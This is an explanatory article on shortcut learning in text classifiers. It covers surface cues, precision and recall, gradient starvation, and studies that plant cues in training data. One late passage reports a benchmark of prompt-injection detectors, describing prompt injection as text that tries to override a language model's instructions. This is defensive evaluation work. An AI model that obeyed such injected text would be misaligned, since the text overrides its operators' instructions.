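# Shortcut learning in text classifiers: why surface cues cause false positives on new data

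## What a shortcut is, and what precision and recall measure

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Shortcut learning is a common fault in which the classifier learns to rely on a pattern that happens to accompany a category in the training data, often a single word, instead of on what makes a text belong to that category. The results look good on data from the same source as the training data, but on other data the classifier flags harmless texts that contain the pattern and may miss real cases that lack it.

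*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes classification as assigning a category to an input. The older way to classify text is to write the rules by hand. Course slides by Ross (2025) give the example of a spam filter that catches any message containing "Viagra", "Sildenafil" or "Cialis". Such rules take a lot of work to maintain, and because they depend on a few keywords, they miss much of what they should catch. In supervised learning, people instead label examples, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. The trained classifier can still amount to a keyword rule, but one that nobody chose or has read.

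### Average loss and the held-out test

Training needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is on one example. This measure is the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training then searches for the parameters θ that make L, the average loss over all N training examples, as small as possible:

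$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_N \mid x_N)}{N}$$

Here x is a text, y is its correct label and p is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The formula doesn't include the reason for a label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of birds. A model trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Most waterbirds in the pictures have water behind them, so the model can also lower its average loss by using the background.

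Developers usually test a trained classifier on a random part of the labelled data that they kept out of training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this test can detect overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. It can't detect reliance on a pattern that runs through the whole collection, because a random split leaves that pattern in both parts. In one example, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. All three score equally well on a held-out set with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions,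 the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position.

The first of those test sets is in-distribution, meaning it comes from the same source as the training data. The second is out-of-distribution because it has the new layout. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that for image classifiers the problem starts before the final test, because developers also choose between versions of a model using data that has the same incidental patterns as the training set.

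Choosing a text classifier by its in-distribution score can also select the less robust one. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) added an artificial link between a cue and the label to collections of book reviews, news articles and film plots, in three different ways. One way was to insert a token that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% of the time in the other. They compared standard training with a method that penalises rules whose fit to the labels varies between the two halves. In all nine experiments, standard training scored higher in-distribution, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but lower after they reversed the link between cue and label, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete reversal is harsher than most changes in real use, so the size of the gap matters less than the ranking.

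### Shortcuts, surface cues and genuine features

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but relies on something other than what defines the label. Suppose a company wants to find complaints among its customers' messages, and many complaints contain the word "refund". A classifier that flags messages because they contain that word is using a shortcut. The word is the surface cue, or cue for short. A cue can also be a format or a structural pattern, such as heavy overlap between two sentences. The genuine feature is the property that makes a message a complaint, which is that the customer is objecting to something the company did or sold. A counterexample is an example that has the cue or its usual label but not both. "Thanks, the refund arrived this morning" is a counterexample because it contains the cue but isn't a complaint. "The kettle leaked on its second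 day and nobody answers my emails" is also one, since it is a complaint that doesn't mention a refund.

Which features count as genuine depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that for sorting the birds by habitat, the background would be the right feature to use and the bird's shape would be a distraction. Likewise, the keyword would suit an accounts department looking for all messages about refunds. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that people expect a rule about shape in the stars and moons example, but nothing in the training data favors that rule.

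The link between a cue and a label can have two origins, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls world-induced and sampling-induced. Unhappy customers ask for their money back more often than happy ones, so the link between refund requests and complaints is world-induced. If the company had also collected its complaints from a refund-request form and its other messages from a general inbox, it would have added a sampling-induced link.

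*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut more strictly, splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Taken literally, this definition leaves out a case that matters for text. If annotators label every message correctly by its meaning, then the meaning determines the label, and the word "refund" adds no information about it, even in the training data. A classifier can still rely on the word because spotting it is easier than working out what a message means. The looser definition above covers this case.

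A correlation between a word and a label in the data doesn't establish that any particular classifier uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an example of such a correlation from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for pairs containing "never" as for pairs without it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether classifiers relied on patterns like this by making small edits that removed a pattern while keeping the meaning, then measuring whether the output changed. Of ten candidate patterns, a classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine and one built on the related model RoBERTa relied on six, although both had the same training data.

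### The name, and a horse

The term "shortcut learning" comes from a 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues, a perspective piece in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They proposed it as a common name for failures that researchers had already been studying separately, under labels such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) lists other names used in language research, including "right for wrong reasons". The common name has not fully replaced the others, and Delzer and Bender complain that researchers working under different labels still mostly cite their own circle.

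Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in public shows in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him and published the results in 1907. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the person asking, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He had been responding to small, involuntary changes in the posture and face of a questioner who knew the answer. Removing the suspected cue while keeping the question the same, as Pfungst did, is still the basic way to test for a shortcut.

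*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a "Clever Hans" image classifier that relied on a source tag to recognise horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its data had this tag, a line of text in the corner. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network for the same task relied on the horse and rider instead, but both systems had excellent test accuracy.

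### Precision and recall in the refund example

The tagged Ferrari is a false positive, meaning that the classifier reports what it is looking for when it isn't there. There are four main measures, all based on counts, for assessing how often this happens. Suppose the company tests its classifier on 1,000 held-out messages, 500 of them complaints. The word "refund" occurs in 450 of the complaints and in 25 of the other messages, the same proportions as in the training data. Suppose also that the classifier uses only one rule, which is to flag every message that contains "refund".

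| Measure | Meaning | Value for the "refund" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged messages that are complaints | 450 / 475 = 94.7% |
| Recall (true-positive rate) | share of complaints that the rule flags | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of other messages that the rule flags | 25 / 500 = 5% |
| Base rate | share of complaints among all messages | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |

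Textbooks and course notes such as *Text Classification* (2026) write precision as TP/(TP + FP) and recall as TP/(TP + FN). TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, and FN the number of false negatives, which here are the complaints that the rule misses.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both get worse when the rule flags harmless messages, but they have different denominators. The 25 wrongly flagged messages are 5% of all harmless messages and 5.3% of all flagged messages. These figures are close only because the base rate is one half. The false-positive rate is calculated from harmless messages alone and recall from complaints alone, so neither changes with the mix of messages, provided the messages of each kind stay the same. Precision is calculated from both kinds, so it changes with the base rate.

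These scores are high for a one-word rule, which gets 925 of the 1,000 messages right. A classifier that looked only for the word, and gave each message the matching probability of being a complaint (94.7% with the word, 9.5% without), would also have a low average loss: 0.26, compared with 0.69 for one that gave every message even odds. Another random 1,000 messages from the same inbox would produce nearly the same numbers, so held-out scores from that inbox would not reveal the shortcut.

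### Four groups of messages

The company can see the shortcut by sorting its test messages into four groups, according to their label and whether they contain "refund". The table below compares the "refund" rule with a second, imaginary classifier that responds to what the messages mean but makes mistakes at the same rate whether or not the word occurs.

| Group | Messages | Flagged by the "refund" rule | Flagged by the second classifier |
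|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, contains "refund" | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Complaint, no "refund" | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Other message, contains "refund" | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Other message, no "refund" | 475 | 0 | 24 |

Both classifiers flag 475 messages, 450 of which are complaints, so they have the same precision, recall and false-positive rate. But the "refund" rule is right about every message in the first and last rows and wrong about every message in the middle two, which contain the counterexamples. The second classifier is right at least 90% of the time in every row.

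*Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of AI agents that pick the wrong tool because of a cue in the question, also defines one group for each combination of label and cue. It measures reliance on a shortcut as the gap between the average loss and the loss in the worst group. The same comparison can be made with accuracy. Both classifiers have an overall accuracy of 92.5%, but worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, is 0% for the "refund" rule and 90% for the second classifier.

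The third row, where the cue is present but the label contradicts it, matters most for false positives. As a first screen, Ravuru and Srivastava check whether a classifier gives the cue's usual label more often in this group than on examples without the cue. Among the harmless messages here, the "refund" rule flags 100% of those with the word and none of those without it. The second classifier flags 4% of those with the word and 5% of those without it, so the word makes no real difference to its predictions.

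This group is small, and it shrinks as the link between cue and label gets stronger. With 25 messages, each mistake changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that a shortage of such examples made choosing between models and tuning them unreliable, even with methods designed to correct shortcuts.

### Two meanings of "probe"

One way round the shortage is to write or collect counterexamples on purpose: a few hundred thank-you notes and delivery questions that mention a refund, say, and as many complaints that don't. Test inputs built to reveal whether a classifier relies on a given cue form a probe set. (A contrast set, which groups a test example with slightly edited versions of it, is a close relative.)

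Researchers also use the word "probe" in a different sense. When a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these numbers as input instead of the words. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind, though they don't use the name. They used a language model called DistilBERT, with its parameters fixed, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained a single linear layer on those numbers. An activation probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up a shortcut like any other classifier, and a probe set is one way to find out whether it has.

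## How training settles on a shortcut: experiments with planted cues

A classifier can settle on a cue even when its training data also contain a genuine feature that predicts the label better. Training changes the classifier's parameters in small steps, and the size of each step depends on how wrong its predictions still are. Once the classifier can label most examples correctly from a cue, little error remains to drive further learning.

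### The gradient, worked through

The effect already appears in logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers. Suppose it receives two numbers for each text: c, the value of the cue, and g, the value of the genuine feature. It multiplies them by the weights u and v and adds the results to get a score z, called the logit. It then converts the logit into p, the probability that the text is positive:

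$$z = u\,c + v\,g, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The label y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The gradient is the slope of the cross-entropy loss L with respect to each weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (p - y)\,c, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (p - y)\,g$$

Each training step changes a weight to reduce the loss, by an amount proportional to the error, p − y, times the feature's value. The error is the same for the cue's weight and the genuine feature's weight. Suppose that in positive texts the cue has the value 1 and the genuine feature only 0.3, because the input represents a text's meaning faintly. If both weights start at zero, the genuine feature's weight grows 0.3 times as fast as the cue's. Its contribution to the logit, weight times value, is then only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times the cue's.

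Both weights are updated in proportion to the same error, so the genuine feature's weight grows more slowly once the cue has reduced that error. At the start, p is 0.5 for every text, so the error on a positive text is 0.5 in size. Once the cue contributes a logit of 3, p is 0.953 and the error is 0.047. The genuine feature is as informative as before, but its weight now grows at about a tenth of its original speed. When the cue's logit reaches 5, the error is 0.007 and the weight grows at about a seventy-fifth of its original speed.

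This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) with two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard ways of limiting overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

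Pezeshki and colleagues also proved a theorem for the simplified case of a very wide network with two classes and two features whose learning is coupled. Making the stronger feature stronger makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. The theorem concerns the end point of training with a penalty on large weights, so in this case more training would not remove the starvation. They proposed penalising large logits instead of large weights, which stops one feature from driving the error close to zero by itself. With that change, the network learned the curved boundary again.

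Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is just as reliable in new data. A proof in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also implies that using a spurious correlation can improve in-distribution performance.

### What happens to the counterexamples

Counterexamples limit how much weight the classifier gives the cue. Suppose 1,000 training texts contain the cue, 950 of them positive and 50 negative. If the classifier uses only the cue, the logit for these texts stops growing at ln(950/50) = 2.94, where p is 0.95. The error is then 0.05 on each positive text and 0.95 on each negative one, so the 50 counterexamples account for half of the remaining error. The classifier could reduce this error by learning the genuine feature. A large model can also memorise the labels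 of the 50 texts by using incidental details, such as a name or a typing error, to recognise each one.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found signs of memorising in image classifiers. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight in training and varied the size of the network. The smallest network had an error rate of 12.4% on its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors but had error rates above 60% on their worst test group. They had fitted the training photographs of blond men but learned little that carried over to new ones.

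Without the extra weight on rare groups, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, so small size alone gave no protection. With the extra weight, training penalised errors on those examples heavily, and a small network lacked the capacity to memorise them, so it had to learn a rule that covered them.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the large networks' behaviour to training's tendency to favour solutions that require less memorising. A cue that works for nearly all examples leaves only a few exceptions to memorise. They tested this on 3,000 artificial data points, 90% of which followed the cue. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large ones levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the cue with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the large models did best.

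Nagarajan and colleagues give a geometric version of this argument in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). They analyse the classifier that separates the training points with the widest possible margin, which is also the one that achieves a fixed margin with the smallest weights. Fitting a few exceptions to the cue usually takes smaller weights than fitting the whole training set, so the classifier can keep its weights small by using the cue for most points and the other features only for the exceptions. Their theorem relates the cue's weight in the final classifier to the ratio between the size of the weights needed for the exceptions and the size needed for all points. The cue's weight must be large if this ratio is close to zero and small if it is close to one.

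In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a text classifier on CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, and recorded the size of each example's gradient. The gradients soon fell to almost zero for the majority of comments, which fitted the cue, but started high and fell later for the minority, which did not fit it. We would expect this order if the classifier first adopted the cue and then memorised the exceptions, although gradient sizes alone can't show that it memorised them.

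### Predictive cues and easy cues

In the worked example, the cue had an advantage unrelated to how well it predicted the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature agrees with the label, which is 0.925 for the word "refund" in the complaints example. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input and use it. They found, both in theory and in experiments, that availability can outweigh predictivity, so a model may rely on an easy cue instead of a more reliable feature. Their theory predicts this bias for a network with one hidden layer of non-linear units, but not for a purely linear one. In a linear model, an early advantage like the cue's may therefore disappear if training goes on long enough.

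Researchers can measure predictivity by counting, but they have no agreed measure of availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that easy features tend to be simple, but definitions of "simple" differ. For instance, one definition counts the straight pieces in the decision boundary, and another counts the parameters a model needs to learn the feature.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues proposed using description length to measure how easily a feature can be extracted from a language model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies this measure to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The method trains a probe on the model's activations to detect a feature, then counts the bits needed to encode the answers with the probe's help. An easier feature needs fewer bits. To measure the genuine feature, the researchers compared texts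 that had only the cue with texts that had both, so that the cue stayed constant. To measure the cue, they compared texts that had only the cue with texts that had neither. Across six sentiment set-ups, the cue took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits as the genuine feature, so the planted cue was easier in some set-ups and harder in others.

A cue's availability and its correlation with the label aren't fully independent. Experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rose as the correlation increased.

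The amount of training data also affects whether a model settles on a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) models learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, which consists of a rule plus corrections for the rule's errors. The rule's description has a fixed length, but the corrections grow with the number of examples. In an invented example, a cue that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per example, and a perfect rule about meaning takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue. The cue then gives the shorter total until there are about 35,000 examples. More data can therefore move a learner from a cue to a genuine feature even if the proportion of counterexamples stays the same.

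### Capital letters and speaker names

In ordinary data, nobody knows exactly how strongly a cue is associated with the label, but researchers can control this by planting the cue themselves. In a student workshop paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained small versions of the language models Llama and Gemma, with about a billion parameters each, to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Singh chose a share of the training sentences, put the negative ones in capitals and the positive ones in lower case, and left the other sentences unchanged.

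When trained without a planted cue, Llama classified 93.2% of clean test sentences correctly and Gemma 91.8%. When 99% of the training sentences had the cue, Llama's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than chance, and Gemma's fell to 60.2%.

Singh also measured the gap between Llama's accuracy on test sentences with the cue and on clean ones. The gap was 14.4 percentage points when 90% of the training sentences had the cue, 17.8 points at 95% and about 51 points at 99%. Most of the increase came as the share of training sentences without the cue fell from 5% to 1%, leaving fewer examples that could have corrected the model's reliance on the cue.

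Exactly how far accuracy falls is uncertain. In a separate comparison at the same 99% ratio, Llama's clean accuracy was 69.6%. That comparison used 10,000 training sentences, about 100 of them untouched. One of the methods compared first trains a model and then looks for its training errors. This first model made only 7 errors on the 10,000 sentences, so it got at least about 93% of the untouched ones right. That is far above the 69.6% on clean test sentences, which suggests that the model had memorised many of the untouched training sentences.

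Singh ran a second experiment in which positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". At the 99% ratio, Gemma still got 84.2% of clean sentences right, compared with 60.2% when the cue was capitals. Probes could read the speaker label from the models' activations almost perfectly. Singh also trained one probe for sentiment and one for the cue, and compared the directions of their weights. The two directions overlapped for capitals but were almost at right angles for speaker labels. Information about a cue can therefore be present in a model without having much influence on its decisions.

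Singh then added a training penalty on this overlap. The penalty raised clean accuracy for both models in the capitals experiment and in another experiment on word overlap between sentences, but it did not improve accuracy for speaker labels. The reported gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where the penalty helped. Four training comparisons would rarely agree so closely, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

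### Words, places and writing styles

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted a wider range of cues. In restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, they inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They then tested BERT on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with it reversed. They did the same with short comments labelled with one of four emotions. Other versions used fifteen phrases similar to "honestly", a sentence naming a country or a city, and texts rewritten in contrasting styles.

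| Planted cue | Yelp, pattern kept | Yelp, pattern reversed | Emotions, pattern kept | Emotions, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| One of fifteen similar phrases | 63.5% | 44.8% | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| A country or a city | 65.0% | 38.1% | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Formal or casual style | 60.8% | 41.5% | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 60.4% | 33.3% | 73.7% | 18.7% |

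The top two rows come close to a direct test of availability, because "Honestly" and the fifteen phrases appeared with the same probabilities and so were equally predictive. Yet reversing the pattern lowered the score on the emotion data by 71 points for the single word and 41 points for the varied phrases. The third row shows that a cue need not be a particular word. The countries and cities in the test data never occurred in training, so BERT must have picked up the categories. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not necessarily more robust.

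A cue can be even smaller than a repeated word. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a single date token at a random place in the training texts of class 1. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. For testing, they put a date into all 25,000 texts. A model trained without the planted dates assigned 10,997 of these texts to class 1, while the model trained with them assigned 24,488. Nearly every text from the other class had become a false positive. Dates appeared only in class 1 during training, so nothing penalised the model for treating a date as a sign of that class.

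Adding more parameters increased reliance on the cue when there was one planted token per text, but generally reduced it when planted tokens made up a tenth of each affected text. The memorising account therefore doesn't imply that larger models are always worse.

### Misinformation detectors that learned sentiment

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted cues in a task where the genuine feature, whether a text is true, is hard to extract. They used a language model to rewrite news stories, rumours and factual claims from 16 datasets, changing the sentiment, the tone or the difficulty of the vocabulary. In training, they paired one version mostly with misinformation and the other mostly with accurate texts. They reversed the pairing in testing.

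A detector built on BERT averaged 78.1% accuracy on the original texts. Its accuracy fell to 9.1% with planted sentiment, 8.8% with planted tone and 7.0% with planted vocabulary. Guessing would give about 50% on a balanced two-way task, so the detector was following the cue in roughly nine cases out of ten. Human reviewers found that the rewriting had mostly preserved whether a text was true, so damage to the content can't explain so large a drop.

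Wan and colleagues also tested detectors trained with the sentiment cue on ordinary sentiment datasets, to see what the detectors had learned instead. Accuracy rose by up to 26.7% after the training, although nobody had trained the detectors to recognise sentiment.

The detector stayed at 73% to 74% when the language model was asked to imitate authors of a certain age or gender. But human judges couldn't identify the intended age or gender either, so the texts probably never contained the cue. Language models that received only instructions, without training on the data, were also nearly unaffected, but their accuracy was already low on the original texts, at 53.9% and 58.8%.

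To remove the cue, the researchers had a language model rewrite every text again before both training and testing. Paraphrasing raised the BERT detector's score from 7.0% to 63.4% when the cue was vocabulary, but only from 9.1% to 14.7% when it was sentiment. Summarizing the texts raised the sentiment score to 40.0%. None of these scores reached the original 78.1%, and rewriting lowered scores by two to four points in the age and gender experiments, where there was hardly any cue to remove.

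### When two features compete on equal terms

In 2026 experiments with the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, researchers trained classifiers on data in which two features were equally predictive, then tested which one each classifier had learned. In one case, every training text was either Spanish computer code or English prose. Tests on Spanish prose and English code showed that the classifier had learned to recognise the language rather than the code. The researchers ran 1,326 such comparisons between pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength score, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which feature the classifier would learn in 92.4% of held-out pairs for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for activation probes.

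The two sets of scores were only weakly related, however. For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it shifted the average activations over the whole text. Fine-tuned classifiers also responded strongly to small inserted strings that barely changed that average. An instruction naming the intended feature usually helped a fine-tuned classifier learn it, but hardly affected the probes. Availability therefore depends partly on the training method, and a cue that misleads one kind of classifier may not mislead another. An AI system did much of the experimental work, and its human supervisor expected at least one of the conclusions to be wrong, so the general pattern deserves more trust than the rank of any one feature.

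### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Most of the classifiers above are discriminative, meaning they learn to predict the label from the text. A generative classifier learns to predict the text from the label. Given a new text, it calculates how probable the text is under each label, weights that probability by how common the label is, and chooses the label with the highest result.

Li and colleagues argue that having to predict every word protects a generative classifier against shortcuts because it always has more to learn, whereas a discriminative model can bring its loss close to zero with a cue alone. Their gradient measurements on CivilComments support the first step of this argument, since the generative classifier's gradient stayed about equally large for majority and minority comments and even grew slightly. Its worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, against 35.7% for a discriminative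 model with the same architecture and number of parameters. Adding ordinary text prediction to the discriminative model did not help (35.4%), so the benefit came from predicting the text separately for each label.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Generative vs Discriminative*. They argue that a model of everything that goes with a label will include the cue. When Bayes' rule turns the text probabilities into label probabilities, a cue that is 19 times as common in one class as in the other, and independent of the rest of the text within each class, adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the logit. The discriminative classifier's logit settled at the same value in the earlier example. Learning the genuine feature as well helps only if that feature contributes enough to override the cue.

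The two papers controlled for different things:

| Comparison | Held equal | Allowed to differ | Better on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CivilComments | architecture, number of parameters, training from scratch | what the model predicts | generative |
| Li and colleagues, artificial data | data | what the model predicts, fitting procedure | generative if the genuine feature is consistent, discriminative if it is noisy |
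| Kasa and colleagues, artificial data | data, optimiser, size to within 6% | what the model predicts | discriminative |
| Kasa and colleagues, film reviews | data, strength of the cue | architecture, pretraining, what the model predicts | discriminative |
| Kasa and colleagues, CivilComments | data, groups, approximate size | architecture, what the model predicts | discriminative |

In the artificial-data experiments, Li and colleagues compared two classical methods, one fitted with an exact formula and the other step by step. Kasa and colleagues trained two small neural networks by the same method, which makes their comparison cleaner. For the film reviews, they had a language model rewrite positive sentences in youth slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training sentences followed this pattern, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a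 generative classifier built on GPT-2, although both were right about 90% of the time overall. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that these two models differ in much more than the direction of prediction, and they rest their causal claim on the artificial data.

CivilComments is the only text collection that both papers used, and their results on it conflict directly. At the largest size that Kasa and colleagues trained from scratch, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 36.7%, against 42.2% for BERT. At the smallest size it had 0%, but this is little evidence about shortcuts, because the model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and its other scores match those of a classifier that labels every comment harmless.

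The generative classifier of Li and colleagues, by contrast, must have flagged many harmless comments, because its overall accuracy was only 79.8%, lower than it would have scored by calling every comment harmless. Li and colleagues chose their settings using a score that gives the toxic and harmless classes equal weight, even though toxic comments are rare, while Kasa and colleagues used one that weights each class by its frequency. A classifier that flags more comments will do better on groups of toxic comments, whether or not it relies less on a cue. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how readily each model flags comments, which worst-group accuracy can't separate from reliance on a shortcut.

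## When a shortcut lowers precision and when it lowers recall

A classifier that relies on a cue loses precision when it flags harmless texts that contain the cue, and loses recall when it misses positive texts that lack it. Which loss is larger depends on how often the cue occurs in each class of the new data.

### The precision formula

Suppose a classifier receives N texts. Let π be the base rate, t the recall and f the false-positive rate. Of the πN positive texts, the classifier flags πtN. Of the (1 − π)N negative texts, it flags (1 − π)fN. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive, so N cancels out:

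$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same relation is often easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The left side is the number of true positives for every false positive. On the right, the first factor depends only on the base rate, and t/f is the rate at which the classifier flags positive texts divided by the rate at which it flags negative ones. If t equals f, precision equals the base rate, so a flagged text is no more likely to be positive than any other text.

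For a rule that flags exactly the texts that contain the cue, t is the share of positive texts with the cue and f is the share of negative texts with the cue. Both can therefore change with the test data while the rule stays the same. Adding negative texts that contain the cue raises f without changing t, and adding positive texts that lack the cue lowers t without changing f.

### The refund rule on changed data

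In the company's original test, 90% of complaints and 5% of other messages contained the word "refund". Suppose the company starts paying refunds automatically, and so many satisfied customers write to ask when the money will arrive that the word occurs in 60% of the other messages. Or suppose the company stops offering refunds, so customers complain about leaks and late parcels without asking for one, and only 30% of complaints contain the word. The table shows how the rule performs in each case, on balanced data and on data where one message in twenty is a complaint.

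| Data | Recall (t) | False-positive rate (f) | Precision, 50% complaints | Precision, 5% complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 90% | 5% | 94.7% | 48.6% |
| More harmless messages with "refund" | 90% | 60% | 60.0% | 7.3% |
| Fewer complaints with "refund" | 30% | 5% | 85.7% | 24.0% |
| Both changes | 30% | 60% | 33.3% | 2.6% |

When harmless refund messages multiply, recall stays at 90%, so a company that tracked only recall would not notice the change. At the 5% base rate, though, its staff would read about 13 harmless flagged messages for every real complaint. When complaints stop mentioning refunds, the rule misses 70% of them. Precision also falls a little, because true positives drop while false positives stay the same. When both changes happen, t is lower than f, and a random sample of messages would contain a higher share of complaints than the messages the rule flags.

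Some tests fully reverse the link between a cue and the label, as Grunenwald and colleagues did with an inserted token. A rule based on the token alone would then have a recall of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100%. Accuracy on such a test can't show whether false positives or false negatives would be more common in use.

The same classifier can also have lower precision on one dataset and lower recall on another. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. One detector, built on DistilBERT, caught 99.2% of attacks phrased in legal vocabulary but flagged 25.4% of harmless legal texts. On computer code, it flagged only 2.9% of harmless texts but caught just 43.5% of attacks. Each test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, so precision was about 80% for law and 94% for code. The false-positive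 rate on legal texts varied widely across five training runs. Changing the subject also alters much more than one cue, so these figures illustrate the two kinds of failure but don't show whether a shortcut caused either.

### Separating the base rate from the mix of negatives

In the refund example, precision fell from 94.7% to 7.3% because the base rate fell and the false-positive rate rose. Only the rise in the false-positive rate is related to the shortcut. On the original balanced data, the rule produces 18 true positives for every false positive. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 5% divides that ratio by 19, which alone would reduce precision to 48.6%. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 60% divides the ratio by 12, which alone would reduce precision to 60%. Together, the two changes divide it by 228, which gives the precision of 7.3%.

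A classifier without a shortcut still loses precision when the base rate falls. The imaginary classifier that responds to meaning would have a precision of 48.6% at a 5% base rate too, but extra harmless messages about refunds would not raise its false-positive rate. Low precision in use is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the false-positive rate has also risen.

The base rate can greatly affect precision, even for a good detector. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, a 2026 paper on detecting fraudulent interactions, gives the example of a detector that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack, but 8.3% if one in a thousand is. Raising the lower figure to 47.4% would require a false-positive rate ten times lower. Accuracy can stay high even when precision is low. Mussmann, Jia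 and Liang (2020) point out in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* that when only one example in 10,000 is positive, a classifier that is wrong about half of what it flags still has an accuracy of 99.99%.

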